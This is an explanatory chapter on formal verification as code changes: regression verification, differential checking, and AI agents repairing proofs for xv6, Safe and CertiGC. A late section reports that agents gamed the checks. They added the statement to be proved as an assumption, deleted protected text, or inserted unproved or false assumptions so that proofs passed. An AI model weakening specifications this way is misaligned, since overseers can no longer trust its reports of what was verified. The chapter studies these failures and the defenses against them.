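The explosion becomes a practical problem when people run many different combinations. Customers may choose which features to install, and an operating system may have hundreds of settings that include or leave out parts of the code. Developers who support several old releases *backport* fixes, which means copying a patch from the newest release into older ones that lack some of the patches it was written alongside. The bank would have the same problem if some branches charged the fee and others didn't. A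 team can limit the number of combinations it has to check by verifying only certain builds and telling users which ones they are, as the seL4 project does.

Another way is to check all the combinations at once, which researchers call *feature-aware verification*. We replace each choice about what to install with a variable in the program. For the bank, let F be 1 if the fee patch is installed and 0 if not, and let T do the same for transfers:

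```
deduct(a):
    set b to b − a − F

withdraw(a):
    if a + F ≤ b, call deduct(a)

transfer(a):
    if T = 1 and a ≤ b, call deduct(a)
```

We then ask a solver for values of a, b, F and T such that b starts at 0 or above and a call leaves it below 0. One answer is a = 10, b = 10, F = 1 and T = 1, which shows both how to trigger the fault and which patches it requires. If we change the check in transfer to a + F ≤ b, no such values exist, so we have proved all four versions of the program correct with one solver query for each function.

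With 20 optional patches there are 20 of these variables, and the formula grows with the amount of code instead of doubling with each patch. The solver may still have to consider a huge number of cases if all the options affect each other. But if withdraw depends only on F, the other 19 options don't affect the check. The method also needs all the options in one place, so it can't check a patch that nobody has written yet.

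### Whether pairs are enough

When nobody can check every combination of patches, it would help to know that checking every pair is sufficient. Testing all the pairs takes few tests, because each test of a program with 20 optional patches exercises 190 pairs at once. Eight well-chosen combinations are enough to try every pair in all four ways: both patches in, both out, and each one without the other.

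In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined reported failures in several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser, and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each one. Most failures needed only one or two, and none needed more than six. This is a good reason to test pairs first, although testing all pairs would have missed some of the failures. The conditions were also mostly particular inputs and settings, which are different from patches.

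Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, in *Optimizing Feature Interaction Detection*, prove a stronger result for a particular kind of system. They call a unit of functionality a *feature* and describe it as a rule: if some condition holds, take certain actions. Each action makes a statement about the system true or false. Two features *interact* if there is a state in which both conditions hold and either of these things happens:

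- applying one feature makes the other's condition false, so it can no longer apply
- applying them in different orders leads to contradictory results

They prove that whenever three features interact, at least two of them already interact as a pair. In a state where all three can apply, there are six possible orders. If some order gets stuck, one feature has made another's condition false, so those two interact. If every order finishes but two orders leave some statement with different truth values, one feature makes it true and another makes it false, so those two interact.

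One example is a metro train with three features. The first raises the fire alarm when a sensor detects smoke. The second applies the emergency brake when the alarm sounds on a moving train. The third disables the emergency brake in tunnels, where the train must not stop. The second and third contradict each other whenever the alarm is on while the train is moving through a tunnel. This conflict doesn't depend on the first feature, although smoke in a tunnel seems to cause a conflict among all three.

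The theorem depends on counting this case as an interaction between two features. If the first feature were missing and nothing else could raise the alarm, the other two would never clash in practice. The definition still counts them as a conflicting pair because it covers every state in which both could apply, including states the system never reaches. Fantechi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have reported true three-way interactions and that people disagree on the definition.

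The theorem also requires that actions only switch statements between true and false, so it doesn't cover subtraction. Suppose withdraw kept a reserve by checking a + 2 ≤ b, and three patches each made deduct take an extra charge of 1. With any one patch, the balance after a withdrawal is at least 1. With any two, it is at least 0, which still meets the specification. With all three, it can reach −1, which violates the specification.

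Merging any two of these patches already violates the strict definition from Sousa and colleagues, because together they take 2 where each alone takes 1. Pairwise checks can therefore be enough for that definition but too weak for a specification like b ≥ 0. For such a specification, someone has to prove that the combination people will run satisfies it.

### A serial-port bug in xv6

Two parts of a program can also fail together without a recent merge. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to help verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel that students modify in their coursework. In the process they found 11 bugs, one of which closely resembles the fault in transfer.

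xv6 prints text by sending it through a serial port. The port has a small queue for the bytes it has yet to send. Two pieces of code write to the queue: a function called `printk`, which prints the kernel's own messages, and the code that prints output from users' programs. Both first check that the queue has room and then add a byte. Either one works correctly if the other is idle. But xv6 runs on several processor cores at once. If the queue has one free place, both pieces of code can see it, both can decide to use it, and the queue overflows.

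Kaashoek and Zeldovich had proved each piece of code correct separately. In the logic they used, a piece of code must own part of the system, such as a region of memory or a device, to rely on that part staying the same, and two owners cannot have exclusive rights to the same part at once. Each proof assumed that its code had the queue to itself while it held its own lock. A *lock* is a marker that only one core can hold at a time, and it protects the queue only if all code that uses the queue takes the same lock. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich tried to combine the proofs into one theorem about the whole system, they had to give the queue to both locks, which the logic did not allow.

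The fix made both pieces of code use one lock. The original design was meant to let `printk` print a message to help students find the problem when their mistakes left the console lock stuck. The verified kernel no longer needed that safeguard.

The project's structure makes such disagreements hard to miss. The proof of each function states what it assumes about the functions it calls, and a separate file connects it to the proofs of those functions. If two proofs rely on incompatible assumptions, the proof assistant Rocq rejects the final theorem. The separate proofs are useful before anyone combines them, but they guarantee nothing about the whole until their assumptions match.

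### AI models and proofs across several functions

AI models have found it much harder to make those assumptions match than to prove one function at a time. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 400 small Dafny programs, each with two to five functions that depend on each other. In 300 of them, the functions form a chain in which each one's output is the next one's input. The models had to write the contracts so that Dafny could verify the whole program.

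Models had passed more than 58 percent of tasks on earlier single-function benchmarks. The best model succeeded on only 2 percent of the chains when it had eight attempts at each, and most models succeeded on less than 1 percent.

One common failure was a contract that was true but too weak. Suppose a model wrote a contract saying only that `deduct` never increases the balance. That is true as long as the amount is not negative, but it doesn't help prove that the balance stays at 0 or above, so the proof of `withdraw` fails even though `withdraw` is correct. In a chain of five functions, one weak contract near the start can make every later proof fail. In other cases, the contracts contradicted the code, or the model lost track of a long argument.

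The low scores partly reflect how the test worked. In the 2025 preprint by Xu, Li and colleagues, which used an earlier set of 300 chains, Claude Sonnet 4 had written the verified programs. It built them from small fragments, checked each with Dafny, and had up to ten rounds to correct mistakes. It succeeded in 564 of 1,200 attempts, or 47 percent. When the same model had to supply the missing contracts, it solved 3.3 percent of the tasks in eight attempts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model that writes its own program can choose contracts that suit it. Still, it suggests that working in small steps with feedback from the verifier makes a large difference.

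The preprint's models also date from 2024 and 2025, and models have since improved quickly, at least on local proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 89 percent on DafnyBench, a benchmark in which models restore missing hints in a program whose specification stays fixed.

The xv6 proof shows that agents can now contribute to proofs that span a whole kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found them effective at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification. But the agents were poor at inventing the abstractions that connect one part to another and at deciding which functions should own which shared data, so the researchers did much of that design themselves.

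## Proving only what changed

When the bank introduced its fee, we had to prove `deduct` again and recheck the functions that call it, but we could ignore the function that prints statements. Researchers have developed several ways to limit the work in this way for larger programs, including programs without specifications.

### Stopping a change at a contract

In a *modular proof*, we prove that each function satisfies its contract. When we reason about code that calls the function, we use only that contract, not the function's code. A teaching handout from Rose-Hulman takes this idea from a 1971 paper by Tony Hoare. A programmer writes a function once and calls it many times, so we should also reason about it once and reuse the result at every call.

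A programmer can therefore rewrite a function without affecting the proofs of its callers, as long as it still meets its contract. Even a new contract may leave those proofs intact. Suppose the old contract requires P and promises Q, while the new one requires P′ and promises Q′. The callers' proofs still hold if:

- P implies P′, so the callers already do enough
- Q′ implies Q whenever P held before the call, so the callers still get what they relied on

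For example, a programmer might make `deduct` do nothing when a > b. The new version has no precondition and works as before whenever a ≤ b, so no caller needs rechecking. The fee patch fails the first condition, because a ≤ b does not imply a + 1 ≤ b.

When a contract change fails either condition, we have to recheck every function that relies on the contract. Often no further rechecking is needed. Suppose a function `pay_bills` calls `withdraw` several times, and the contract of `withdraw` guarantees only that the balance stays at 0 or above. The patched `withdraw` still meets that guarantee, so the proof of `pay_bills` still holds. If the contract had also guaranteed that `withdraw` takes exactly `a` from the balance whenever it pays out, we would have to recheck `pay_bills` too, and perhaps its callers.

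A contract that guarantees less therefore limits the effects of changes better, but it also gives callers less to rely on. An invariant of the whole system doesn't limit them this way, which is why reply capabilities took the seL4 team so much work.

### The old version as the specification

Most code has no contracts. Strichman and Godlin argued in *Regression Verification* that it is unrealistic to expect programmers to specify industrial software beyond simple assertions, because describing what code should do can be as hard as writing it. Regression testing avoids this problem by comparing the new version's output with the old version's. Strichman and Godlin proposed using proofs to make the same comparison.

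*Regression verification* means proving that two versions of a program behave the same, or differ only in a stated way. Godlin and Strichman (2013), in *Regression verification*, gave three reasons why this should be easier in practice than proving a program correct. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. The problem also splits naturally into smaller ones, and in most practical cases there is a ready-made invariant for loops and recursive functions (those that call themselves).

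Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, defined several kinds of equivalence. The basic one is *partial equivalence*: if both versions receive the same input and both finish, they return the same value. We can try their proof rule on a function that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. The old version is:

```
sum(n):
    if n = 0, return 0
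    otherwise return n + sum(n − 1)
```

A programmer swaps the two branches and the two sides of the addition:

```
sum(n):
    if n ≠ 0, return sum(n − 1) + n
    otherwise return 0
```

The proof takes three steps.

1. Replace the inner call to `sum` in both versions with the same unknown function U. All we know about U is that it gives equal outputs for equal inputs.
2. Compare the two bodies. If n = 0, both return 0. Otherwise the old one returns n + U(n − 1) and the new one returns U(n − 1) + n. These are equal whatever U is.
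3. Conclude that the two original functions are partially equivalent.

The argument is an ordinary induction, even though step 1 seems to assume what we want to prove. The call sum(0) makes no further calls, so step 2 shows that the versions agree on it. The call sum(1) relies only on sum(0), so the versions agree on sum(1) too, and so on. A call that finishes makes only finitely many further calls, so the argument eventually reaches it. The proof doesn't use the fact that the sum is n(n + 1)/2.

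### False differences

Now suppose the programmer instead changes the old version to handle negative numbers:

```
sum(n):
    if n ≤ 0, return 0
    otherwise return n + sum(n − 1)
```

At n = −1, this version returns 0. The body of the old version gives −1 + U(−2), and since U could be any function, a solver can choose U(−2) = 5 and report that the results are 4 and 0. But the real old version never returns on this input, because sum(−1) calls sum(−2), which calls sum(−3), and so on forever. The two versions agree on every input for which both return, so they are partially equivalent and the reported difference is false. The report may still be useful to the programmer, since only the old version hangs.

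Partial equivalence can also hold for every update but fail between the first version and the last. Suppose three versions of a function differ only on negative numbers, where version 1 returns 0, version 2 never stops, and version 3 returns −1. Version 2 is partially equivalent to each of the others because it never returns a value on the inputs where they differ. But versions 1 and 3 return different answers, so they are not partially equivalent. Godlin and Strichman have a second rule for proving that two versions finish on the same inputs. It requires matching functions to make the same calls, with the same arguments, under the same conditions. If we prove both properties after every update, the thousandth version must behave like the first.

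The main rule can also fail when both versions always finish. One of Godlin and Strichman's examples adds two numbers at a time:

```
sum(n):
    if n ≤ 1, return n
    otherwise return n + (n − 1) + sum(n − 2)
```

If the other version also returns n when n ≤ 1 but goes down one step at a time, the rule compares n + U(n − 1) with n + (n − 1) + U(n − 2). Nothing connects U(n − 1) to U(n − 2), so the proof fails.

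We can fix this by *unrolling* the slower version once, which means replacing its inner call with a copy of the function's body. For n ≥ 3, both versions then return n + (n − 1) + U(n − 2). We check the remaining inputs with the real functions instead of U. Both return n when n ≤ 1 and 3 when n = 2. Sayedoff and Strichman (2022), in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*, extended this method to functions that call themselves in several places and automated the search for a suitable unrolling. They note that sometimes none exists, for example when one version adds up a list from the front and the other from the back.

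A solver can sometimes find a less obvious connection between two versions. In *Automating Regression Verification*, Felsing, Grebing and colleagues (2014) compared the ordinary `sum` with a version that carries a running total s. To compute sum(5), the second version calls sum(5, 0), then sum(4, 5), then sum(3, 9). Throughout, sum(n) + s = sum(n, s). A solver found this relation in about three seconds, and setting s = 0 shows that the two versions give the same result. Felsing and colleagues argue that the difficulty of such a proof depends mainly on the difference between the versions rather than the size of the program.

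To check a whole program, the tool starts with functions that call no others and works up to their callers. Once it has proved two versions of a function equivalent, it replaces calls to both with calls to the same unknown function, so each later check involves only two function bodies.

Replacing a called function with an uninterpreted symbol, U, can hide information that the proof needs. *Regression Verification using Impact Summaries* (Backes, Person and colleagues) gives the example of a function that takes x, a multiple of 4, adds 4 and calls a helper to check whether the result is even. If a programmer changes the 4 being added to 2, the result is still always even. But a tool that has replaced the helper with U compares U(x + 4) with U(x + 2) and reports a difference. The paper's method instead works out which statements the edit could affect and compares only the behaviour that depends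 on them. This avoids such false differences, but it covers loops and recursion only up to a chosen depth.

### Intended differences and proof times

Equivalence is most useful for changes that should not affect behaviour, such as refactoring. A programmer who wants to change some behaviour can still prove that the rest stays the same. If the bank adds a setting F for the fee, we can require the new program to match the old one whenever F = 0.

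In *Modular Regression Verification for Reactive Systems*, Weigl, Ulbrich and Lentzsch tested this on software for a small model factory with a crane, a stamp and a conveyor belt. An earlier method, which compared the two complete programs, had taken up to a day to run even on this simple case. Weigl and colleagues instead split the programs into matching parts and compared those. They tested the method on three changes to the software.

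| Change to the factory | What they proved | Complete programs | Matching parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New sensor, in preparation for a later change | Same behaviour | 9 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Crane moves other pieces while the stamp is working | Same behaviour if all pieces are metal | 750 seconds | 7 seconds |
| One angle sensor replaces three position switches | Same behaviour if the angle matches the old switch positions | No result after an hour | 35 seconds |

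For the third change, they had turned off a simpler check that could prove the two programs equivalent in about half a second, because they wanted to test the benefit of splitting the program. Much of the speed-up probably came from the factory's timers, because a tool that examines the whole program has to follow every wait step by step.

These are only three selected changes to one demonstration system. The times also leave out the work of the user, who has to supply a contract for each pair of parts. The contract for the third change, for example, states which range of angles corresponds to each of the old switches.

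### Checking only for new failures

Describing every intended difference can be a lot of work. Lahiri observes in *Differential program verification* that two versions of a function are rarely equivalent after a new feature, a bug fix or even refactoring. In *Differential Assertion Checking*, Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013) therefore ask only whether the new version has a *differential error*. An *assertion* is a condition that should hold at a particular point in a program. The new version has a differential error if, from some starting state, the old version can finish without violating an assertion but the new version can finish after violating one. Otherwise, the new version is *relatively correct*.

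Suppose `deduct` ends with the assertion b ≥ 0. If we check the fee version of `deduct` alone, without a contract, a solver warns about every call with a + 1 > b. Differential assertion checking ignores calls that also fail in the old version, such as deduct(15) at b = 10. It warns only about calls with a = b, where the old version leaves 0 and the new one leaves −1. Callers of `deduct` now have to avoid this case. If we check `withdraw` instead, the complete fee patch produces no warning, although customers end up with different balances.

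Lahiri and colleagues used a function that copies text as a larger example. Proving that it never reads or writes outside the allowed memory normally requires facts about the size of both memory areas. Without these facts, they proved that the corrected version accesses only memory that the faulty version also accessed. When they checked the reverse, the solver found the bug, which is that the faulty version still reads one character when the size is 0.

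They also applied the method to bug fixes in seven small programs, most of them based on real security flaws. For six, their tool proved that the fix did not make the program access any new memory. The seventh needed one extra fact, which they supplied by hand.

The number of false alarms matters because developers soon stop reading a long list of them. In another experiment, Lahiri and colleagues checked 127 versions of seven C programs for a common memory error, using a pointer that points to nothing. Most versions contained deliberate faults of other kinds. Checking each new version alone produced warnings for 110 of them, and differential checking reduced this to 50.

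Many of the remaining warnings were false. On the six smaller programs, differential checking flagged 35 of 89 versions, but it flagged only 10 when the tool examined all the functions together. That more precise check took 10 to 100 times as long in many cases and ran out of memory on the largest program. The tool followed each loop for only two iterations in this experiment, so a version without warnings could still have an error in a later iteration.

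*Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo and Lahiri, 2014) presents a related method that works out conditions under which the old version is safe, then checks the new version under those conditions. Developers therefore see fewer warnings about problems that were already there.

### Verification in everyday development

Developers also need the results in time to use them. In *Continuous Reasoning*, O'Hearn (2018) describes formal reasoning that follows a codebase as it changes and fits how programmers already work. His main example is Infer, a tool Facebook used to look for bugs in its apps.

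Infer works out contracts for functions automatically. For one function in O'Hearn's talk slides, *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, it infers that callers must supply two separate lists and that only the first will remain afterwards. With these contracts, Infer can analyse a patch without reanalysing the whole codebase. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, O'Hearn credits this modular approach with making the analysis practical for very large programs.

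Facebook first ran Infer on code already in the main codebase, and programmers fixed almost none of the bugs it reported. When Facebook ran the same analysis during code review, programmers fixed about 70 percent, probably because they were still thinking about the patch and had to revise it anyway. According to the slides, programmers went on to fix more than 100,000 bugs before the code reached users. Infer finds bugs, but it does not prove that a patch with no warnings is correct.

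Amazon runs proofs this way for s2n, its library that implements TLS, the protocol that protects much of the data sent over the internet. Many Amazon services use s2n. The proofs cover selected parts of the library, such as the code that checks whether a message is authentic. Whenever someone changes the code, a server automatically reruns the proofs, with little or no work for the developers.

By 2026, large proof projects also checked changes routinely. Lean checks each change to mathlib before it is merged, and the seL4 team's server similarly rechecks the kernel's proofs. AI agents can run a proof checker even more often, after every attempted edit.

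### Where these methods stop working

An equivalence proof does not catch bugs that the old version already had. The original `withdraw` accepts negative amounts, so any equivalent new version does too. Differential assertion checking also ignores failures the old version already had. Weigl and colleagues see some value in proving equivalence for machines that have run safely for years, because the proof extends people's confidence in the old software to the new version. But it cannot justify more confidence than the old version deserved.

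**Shared data.** Suppose the bank starts storing each balance b in cents instead of whole dollars. Every function that reads or writes b has to change, and so does every contract that mentions it. The old and new versions also no longer receive the same inputs, so we have to compare them using the relation new b = 100 × old b. Data structures linked by memory addresses cause a similar problem even when their design stays the same. Strichman and Godlin point out that two versions may store identical lists at different addresses, and a tool that compares the addresses will treat the lists as different inputs.

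Program equivalence is undecidable, so no tool can determine for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Treating called functions as unknown makes each check decidable, but produces some differences that aren't real. Following loops only to a fixed depth avoids many of these, but doesn't cover longer runs. Other tools may run until someone stops them, and an unfinished equivalence proof normally guarantees nothing.

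Böhme, Oliveira and Roychoudhury, in *Partition-Based Regression Verification*, address this last problem by dividing the inputs into groups and comparing the versions on one group at a time. If time runs out, the results for the finished groups still hold. One of their examples is a program that returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A patch adds 1 to the input first. The method finds three groups:

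- negative inputs, where both versions return 0
- the input 0, where the result changes from 0 to 1
- positive inputs, where the result goes up by 1

Tests with −1 and 1 would run every path through both versions and reveal that they differ, but would miss the change at 0.

**Intended changes.** When a tool finds a difference, someone has to decide whether it is a bug. Strichman and Godlin warn that a single change can produce exponentially many examples of different behaviour, so developers cannot approve them one by one. They suggest letting developers describe the allowed differences with a formula. For the fee patch, the formula could require the new version's balance to be 1 lower than the old version's whenever both pay out. It must also cover withdraw(10) at b = 10, where the old version pays out and the new one refuses. We can't determine from the old code whether the bank wants to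 refuse that customer or waive the fee, so someone has to decide, write the answer into the specification and update the proof.

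## Repairing proofs with AI agents

Incremental methods leave less of a proof to redo after a change, but someone still has to redo it. Researchers began to automate this work before language models could help. Talia Ringer and colleagues built two tools for Rocq. After a programmer repairs one proof by hand, PUMPKIN PATCH (2018) compares the old and new versions, extracts the difference, and tries to reuse it on other proofs that the same change broke. PUMPKIN Pi (2021) handles changes to how a program represents its data. If the bank swapped the order of the fields in its account records, each old record would correspond to exactly one new record, and the tool could use this correspondence to turn proofs about the old records into proofs about the new ones. Such tools help less with a change like the bank's fee, where someone first has to work out a new contract for `deduct`.

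### The repair loop

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out a task over many steps by reading files, editing them and running programs. To repair a proof, it works in a loop:

1. A programmer changes the code, and the proof checker reports where the old proof now fails. After the fee patch, this would be the line in step 3 that still subtracts a.
2. The agent reads the error, looks up related code and proofs, and edits the proof.
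3. The agent runs the checker again. If the checker rejects the proof, the new error message guides the next attempt.
4. The loop ends when the checker accepts the whole proof, or when the agent runs out of attempts.

The agent doesn't have to be reliable, because a wrong proof wastes time but the checker rejects it. The agent is therefore not part of the trusted base.

Repeating the repair loop helps. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite et al., 2026) tested a language model on twelve broken Isabelle proofs, with three runs per proof. The model produced valid repairs in 22 of the 36 runs when it had a single attempt, and in 31 when it had up to four attempts and saw the checker's error messages. Most of the gain came from proofs that the model could already repair some of the time. The number repaired at least once rose only from ten to eleven, and no version of the loop repaired the twelfth. The experiment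 can't separate the benefit of the error messages from that of extra attempts.

### Twenty-six updates to xv6

The xv6 kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified it in 102 days, and their proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Scripts generated about a fifth of these lines, and agents wrote the rest. The project cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers.

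The proof is about the compiled kernel, the bytes that the processor runs. This means the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, but it makes the proof very sensitive to change. One extra line of C can move many functions to new addresses, which breaks every proof that mentions one of those addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair all these proofs after every recompilation.

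The proof was moved to a new version of the kernel 26 times during the project, and 25 of these repairs could be measured from the agents' logs. The median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and 2 prompts from a person. The shortest took 2 minutes and the longest 12.2 hours. Together, the 25 repairs took 39.5 hours, or 1.8 percent of the project's total agent time.

Most of this work was mechanical. The median update changed 2,822 lines of specification and proof, mainly because addresses had moved. The agents also wrote tools that made later repairs easier, for example by letting proofs refer to a function by name instead of by address.

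The longest repair took almost a third of the total time. The update added a check to the C code and moved most of the kernel's functions, so the agent had to change the specification as well as the addresses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that changing existing specifications was the slowest part of the whole project. Each round of revisions could take about an hour and often revealed only one more problem.

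The agents failed at first on some of the larger changes. In one case, the researchers wanted every specification to mention which processor core was running the code. The agent kept rewriting specifications and proofs without getting closer to finishing. In cases like this, the researchers watched the agent for several days, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. These changes affected the whole proof, like the reply capabilities that took the seL4 team about a person-year.

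The proof also depends on a formal model of the processor, which is part of its trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated this model three times. The first update fixed a bug that the proof had revealed, in which one core could accidentally restore memory access that another core had just withdrawn. Repairing the proof took 10.9 hours because the fix came with other changes to the model and required new proofs about the tables that control access to memory. The other two updates were narrower, and their repairs took 1.7 and 0.8 hours.

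They also replaced their simple model of shared memory with a more realistic one. One agent tried for about two days to adapt the proof of the disk cache and failed. Two other agents then reviewed its plan, and the three passed it back and forth about ten times within a few hours. After that, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

These costs are low, but the 26 updates happened while the proof was still growing. Checking the finished proof takes about 81 minutes, longer than the median repair took, so many of the repairs probably involved a smaller proof or were completed without a full check.

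### Source changes and compiler changes

In *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026) measured repairs after individual changes. They studied programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, many of which control large sums of money. An agent took a little over 18 hours to prove that the compiled version of one of these programs, a digital wallet called Safe, matched its specification.

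The researchers then started from an earlier version of Safe and applied three real changes in order, with an agent repairing the proof after each one. Separately, they changed the compiler's settings but not the source code.

| Change | Source lines added / removed | Proof lines added / removed | Prompts | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to an earlier version | 11 / 58 | 3,216 / 3,917 | 1 | 1 h 41 min |
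| First step forward | 24 / 10 | 2,468 / 2,445 | 1 | 44 min |
| Second step forward | 28 / 0 | 2,821 / 2,020 | 1 | 39 min |
| Third step forward | 6 / 1 | 1,781 / 1,431 | 1 | 1 h 23 min |
| Compiler optimises more for speed | 0 / 0 | 2,380 / 2,221 | 1 | 28 min |
| Compiler uses a different pipeline | 0 / 0 | 11,437 / 7,501 | 14 | 11 h 3 min |

The size of a source change poorly predicted how long the repair took. The third step forward changed 7 lines, but its repair took twice as long as the repair for the second, which added 28. As in xv6, most of the edits to the proof only updated addresses.

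The different compiler pipeline took by far the most work to repair, although the source hadn't changed. It rearranged the functions and generated new code for reading inputs and allocating memory, so the repair was largely a new proof. The agent also had to change the specification in six places, because the compiler had inserted checks that the source doesn't contain. The new theorem has the extra assumption that the account running the program exists. Half of the 14 prompts were used to approve changes to the specification and this assumption. Four more were used to resolve a mismatch in how the specification and the compiled program handled certain inputs.

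### Whether the old proof helps

The agent repaired the proof after each source change to Safe in less than a tenth of the time that the first proof took, probably because it could reuse most of the old proof. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the third step forward ended at the same version of Safe that the agent had originally proved. The agent wasn't allowed to see the original proof, but it was repairing a proof derived from the original, which may already have suited that version well.

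Lwin (2026), in *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components*, tested more directly whether old proofs help agents verify updated code. Agents wrote twelve updates to six small Python functions. Other agents then had to prove that each new version met its contract and was compatible with the old version. Each update had two trials with the old proofs and two without, and agents had three attempts per trial. They succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with the old proofs and 10 of 24 without.

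The whole difference came from one function, which handles Python package names. Its old proof happened to show how VeriPy describes text patterns, information that the agents without the proof lacked. When Lwin gave this information to both groups and repeated the trials for that function, both groups succeeded on the first attempt every time.

VeriPy therefore doesn't show that old proofs make success more likely, but they may save some effort. In the ten pairs of trials where both groups succeeded, the agents with the old proofs needed 12 attempts in total and those without them needed 16. The functions had only 5 to 17 lines, so an agent that started from nothing didn't have much to rebuild. Reuse should matter more for a program like Safe, where the agent had written about 32,000 lines of proof, most of which survived each source change.

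### When a change makes the invariant false

A repair is harder when the old proof relied on something that is no longer true. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes such a case in CertiGC, a verified garbage collector (a program that frees memory that is no longer in use). Most data is needed only briefly, so CertiGC often cleans up only the youngest objects. It keeps a young object if something still in use refers to it. To save time, it doesn't search all the older objects for such references.

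This was safe in the original version because objects could not change after the program had created them, so an old object could never refer to a younger one. The proof used this as an invariant. Wang was extending the collector to support objects that can change, which lets a program make an old object refer to a new one. The collector might then free the new object while the program still needs it. To prevent this, the extended collector keeps a list of all references from older objects to younger ones and checks it when it cleans up.

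The old invariant was now false, so an agent proposed a new one, which requires every reference from an older object to a younger one to be on the list. Wang considered how the collector works and decided that this was the right condition. Updating the existing proofs to use it took 59.3 hours of agent time and 415 prompts over twelve days. People had already done much of the groundwork, including a proof of the function that processes the list.

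Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still assumed the old invariant. The proof about the C code therefore did not cover the new feature, because it applied only to programs that never make an old object refer to a younger one. The assumption came from the earlier, human-written proof.

The same thing could happen at the bank. Suppose customers may now overdraw their accounts by up to 100. The check in `withdraw` becomes a ≤ b + 100, and the invariant becomes b ≥ −100. If the contract of `withdraw` still requires b ≥ 0 beforehand, the checker will accept the proof of `withdraw`, because a ≤ b + 100 implies b − a ≥ −100 whatever b is. But the proof covers only customers who are not yet overdrawn. A proof of the whole system would expose the mistake, unless its theorem made the same assumption.

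### What a checker does not catch

A checker doesn't test whether a theorem is the one the developer wanted, so an agent that can edit the whole file can weaken the theorem instead of repairing the proof. After the fee patch, the agent could add the assumption that the new balance is never negative. The proof would then be trivial but valid, and the checker would accept it.

Woodcock and colleagues measured how often a model repairing a proof changes text it isn't allowed to edit. They marked the editable part of each file and compared the files before and after the repair. In 180 runs across five versions of the repair loop, Isabelle accepted 144 repairs. In six of these, the model had changed text outside the editable part. One repair added the statement it was supposed to prove as an assumption, and the other five deleted text around the proof.

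Six accepted repairs broke the rule against changing anything outside the marked region. All six involved the same two proofs and occurred when the model could edit the whole file and had several attempts, a setting that produced 69 accepted repairs. Six in 69 should not be read as a rate of cheating, because even harmless reformatting outside the region would break the rule.

Similar cases occurred in the other studies. While trying to prove one function in xv6, an agent changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug it had not recognised. Another xv6 theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it was worthless because it assumed that the computer always restarts with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had noted this assumption in a long design document, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned of it only when they asked whether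 all the work was finished. In VeriPy, Lwin found that a file of supporting lemmas could introduce a false assumption. Anything follows from a false assumption, so Lean accepted the proof, and VeriPy reported that the function met its contract unconditionally. VeriPy now rejects such files.

*Specification drift* is a slower form of this problem, in which people or agents keep adjusting a specification to make its proof easier. Wang warns against strengthening a theorem's assumptions for this reason. Each new assumption may be reasonable, such as that the Safe account exists. But if ten repairs each add one, the final theorem covers only the cases that meet all ten. Repeated repairs preserve a guarantee's strength only if the specification stays the same or someone approves every change to it.

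### Edit contracts and locked statements

The simplest remedy is to limit what the agent can change. CAPRI does this with an *edit contract* (unrelated to function contracts), a file that lists which text the agent may edit and which commands it may not use. CAPRI accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and a separate program confirms that the protected text is unchanged, byte for byte.

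In one version of the experiment, the model could return only the body of the proof, so it could not alter the theorem. It made 29 valid repairs in 36 runs and never broke the edit contract. In the comparable version, the model had access to the whole file and made 31 valid repairs, but three other runs ended with altered protected text. Woodcock and colleagues recommend the narrower access as the default. A developer can widen it when a repair needs a new definition or a helper lemma.

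Developers can also train models to leave the program and its specification unchanged. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) gave their model no reward for a proof if the model had changed either one.

Protecting the text of a theorem isn't always enough. Suppose the bank has proved that `withdraw(a)` never lowers the balance by more than `cost(a)`, and an agent changes the definition of `cost(a)` from `a + 1` to `a + 50`. The theorem's text stays the same, and its proof may still work, but the bank can now charge customers a fee of 50 per withdrawal.

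*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu et al., 2026) addresses this problem for Lean. When a person approves a theorem, the tool stores a fingerprint of the statement and of every definition it depends on. It computes the fingerprints after Lean expands all notation, so formatting changes don't affect them. If a later patch changes one of these definitions, the tool sends the theorem back for review. People can also lock a statement or definition, and the tool then blocks any patch that changes its meaning.

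Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of mathlib. They treated 12,898 statements as approved, and the tool sent 118 of them (less than 1 percent) back for review. Every text-only method they tried either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many statements. In 344 runs with an AI agent, no change to a locked statement got through. However, updating Lean or a library the project uses sends every approved statement in the affected files back to the reviewer.

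When the bank introduces its fee, a person still has to unlock the contract of `deduct` and approve the new one.

### What people still have to read

When agents write the proofs and a program checks them, people can spend their time on the specification and the trusted base. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Rocq to list every definition that their main theorem depends on, which came to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 for the processor model. Agents had written almost 1.3 million lines, so people can leave nearly all of them unread.

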